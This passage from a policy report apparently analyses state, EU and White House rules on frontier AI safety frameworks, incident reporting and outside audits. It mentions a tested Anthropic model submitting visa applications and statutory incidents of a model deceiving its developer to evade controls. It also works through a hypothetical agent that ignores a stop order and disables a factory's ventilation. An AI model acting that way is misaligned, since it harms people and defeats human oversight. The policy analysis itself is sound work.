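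The light consequences may also explain why Anthropic declared the threshold met. In August, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither in November, but it gave up little by being honest, so the episode is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the same finding meant suspending a model.

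The forecast behind Anthropic's decision also needs to be checked. Anthropic could give METR a dated copy, with the expected rate of progress for each of the next four quarters, and publish it a year later, when it would be of little use to competitors. Readers could then compare the forecast with what happened. If the rate of progress had not doubled, Anthropic would have to explain why and should trust its next forecast less.

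## What laws and government agreements require

Anthropic set both the threshold it met in November 2026 and the mild consequences of meeting it. Developers can rewrite their own policies, but not the law. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already bind the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act and much of an Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Six companies have also agreed with the White House to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody can enforce that agreement. None of these texts specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to withhold a model.

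### Who the state laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces its text. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Illinois governor signed on 6 July 2026.

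All three apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally capable model has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework. The main penalty clauses also cover only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident risks no fine under them.

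Each law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The laws specify how severe the harm must be but not how probable. One company could treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year as material while another ignored it, and the statutes would not determine which was right.

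The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot exclude its model's advice on weapons just because a competitor's model gives the same advice. On this point, the states are stricter than developers who measure marginal risk against their competitors' models.

### Thresholds, reports and penalties

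A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. New York requires the description to be detailed. No state sets the thresholds or requires them to be strict, so a company could comply with thresholds that its models will not reach for years. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the rewritten law has no such ban.

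| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework must cover thresholds | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
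| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore still relax a standard eight days before a release, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

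New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, conceals an incident, violates its framework or misleads the public about it. The amendment cut the penalties allowed from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so the publicity of a lawsuit probably deters such a company more than the fine does.

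The states' definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If thieves copy a model's weights but no one has yet been hurt, no state deadline starts, whereas the EU Code gives the company five days to report. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms would not have counted as a critical safety incident. On the published facts, OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have counted either.

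### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor gets unredacted documents and anything else the work reasonably requires, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer also chooses the auditor, and the Act does not stop it from replacing a critical auditor the next year.

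The auditor mainly checks whether the company does what it has promised. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied with the part of the Act on frameworks, which includes following its own framework, and must explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. The Act does not tell the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough. For the imaginary Model K, an auditor would confirm that the company ran its 60 attacks and applied its limit of 0.33 in 10,000 a year, but would not have to ask whether five attempted attacks a year was a sensible guess.

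An auditor might be able to go further, because one clause in the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. An auditor who checks compliance with that whole part could ask what grounds the company had for calling the risk low, though a cautious audit firm may well prefer not to.

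The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act has no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear as late as 2029.

### California's plans for auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors, though it does not require audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, describes two measures that the legislature passed in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for organisations that verify AI. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

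PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (December 2026) reported a more ambitious proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. It would not bind developers unless it becomes law. These auditors would work more like bank examiners than like the auditors who would visit once a year under Illinois's approach, and they could notice a missing filter within days. The closest precedent is METR's team at Anthropic, which stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. A statute could fix that weakness if it also removed the company's power to appoint and dismiss auditors.

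### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as planned. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. It did not propose moving the date for general-purpose models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

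A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 of the EU AI Act then requires it to test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its hardware. The Act itself sets no criterion for acceptable risk and requires no outside audit. Companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they meet these duties.

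The AI Office may first demand documents. If these are not enough, it may test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it may ask the company to add safeguards. Under Article 93, the Commission may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

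Under the rules described here, no American regulator has a comparable power over a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme in which developers can give security agencies early access to models that are good at hacking. The scheme is voluntary and does not let the government block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

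### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord had four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the government's AI task force met SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement:

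- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor "to monitor model safety". It also announces how it will introduce controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for these controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance with the accord by the same date.

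Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called it "morally binding". A company that misses a date faces no penalty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its first date by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The promise on board reviews is weaker still, because it commits companies only to aim to hold the meetings.

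The accord may still have some effect. It brings in outside auditors a year before Illinois does, and anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. The task force has also told companies to report and immediately fix rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It warned that it would not accept late notification, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October.

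### A serious fault in Model K

Suppose Model K's developer is large and has signed both the EU Code and the accord. At 9:00 on Monday 7 June 2027, three months after the model's release, the developer learns that an agent running on Model K did not stop when ordered to and switched off the ventilation in a German factory. Two workers are in hospital with serious injuries, and similar agents are still running elsewhere. Because this loss of control caused bodily injury, it is a critical safety incident under the laws of all three states, none of which limits reporting to harm within the state.

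| Deadline | To whom | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June, 9:00 | A suitable law enforcement or public safety authority | Disclosure under all three state laws, because the other agents pose an imminent danger |
| 10 June, 9:00 | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Incident report |
| 22 June | California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident report |
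| 22 June | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report under the Code for serious harm to health, then regular updates |
| Immediately | The White House task force | Report and repair, with no legal penalty |
| By the release of the repaired model | The public | New transparency report, if the company has substantially modified the model |
| 30 days after a material change to its framework | The public | The new framework and the reasons for the change |

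The company also has to update the Model Report it filed with the AI Office. If it missed the deadlines in all three states and these were its first violations, it could face penalties of up to $3 million in total. In the EU, the fine would be for breaching the Act's duty to report without undue delay, since the Code's deadlines are not law.

No state law requires the company to switch off Model K. But if its own framework says it will suspend a model in such a case, ignoring the framework is a violation in California and New York, and from 2028 in Illinois. The EU Code lets the company continue only if it has determined that the risk is still acceptable.

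The table leaves out the owners of the other factories because neither the state laws nor the Code entitles them to a warning, although their contracts or other laws may. They are also unlikely to hear from the states, which exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. These summaries are due from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

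If the company had found the fault in its own tests, before an agent hurt anyone, it would probably have had no incident to report to any state. Under the Code, a near miss would require only an updated Model Report, so the duty to warn is weakest while a warning could still prevent the injury.

### Whether the law should require audits

The main argument for legally requiring independent review is that developers write their own criteria and judge whether they have met them. They can also end a voluntary review whenever it becomes inconvenient. Requiring review of every large developer removes the commercial disadvantage of undergoing it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, support letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check the companies' claims. They think California still has to strengthen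 its capacity to check them.

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accountants, who stake their reputation on a client's figures. But in its own example, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out, so the threat to the firm's reputation did not prevent a bad audit. Auditors also need independence rules like those in Illinois, and probably stronger ones.

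Opponents can reply that auditors have no settled standards to apply. The only widely recognised American framework for AI risk, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, is voluntary. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues also warn that governments could entrench poor policies by acting too early, but they consider waiting equally dangerous.

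This objection applies mainly to audits of adequacy, because no public body has decided what an adequate limit is. An audit of adherence checks questions of fact, such as whether a filter was running on every channel.

If auditors check only whether companies follow their own frameworks, companies that can be fined for breaking them have a reason to promise less and keep their frameworks vague. New York's new office can write rules to implement the law, so it could partly fix this by requiring the detail that the statute calls for. It would be better for a regulator to set the acceptable level of risk and for auditors to check whether a company's evidence shows that it meets that level.

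The shortage of auditors is a problem, but Illinois has left 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. Ordinary audit firms can do much of the procedural work if they hire some specialists, as they are expected to do under the Act. California's register might reduce the supply of auditors at first by excluding people who have not yet qualified.

Cost is a weaker objection. If an audit took ten people six months and each cost $400,000 a year, the bill would be $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois would require to pay for one. These figures are invented, but the real cost would have to be many times higher to be a serious burden. The audit is also yearly rather than tied to a release, so it need not delay a launch.

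The conflict between state and federal rules is harder to judge. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. The laws' definitions and frameworks support the second view, but their incident deadlines and audit requirements differ. A company can meet every deadline by following the shortest.

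Federal law could still displace all three. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal to override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected it in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on transparency and independent verification, so a federal law might include its own audit requirement. Each state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of its own, but Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits.
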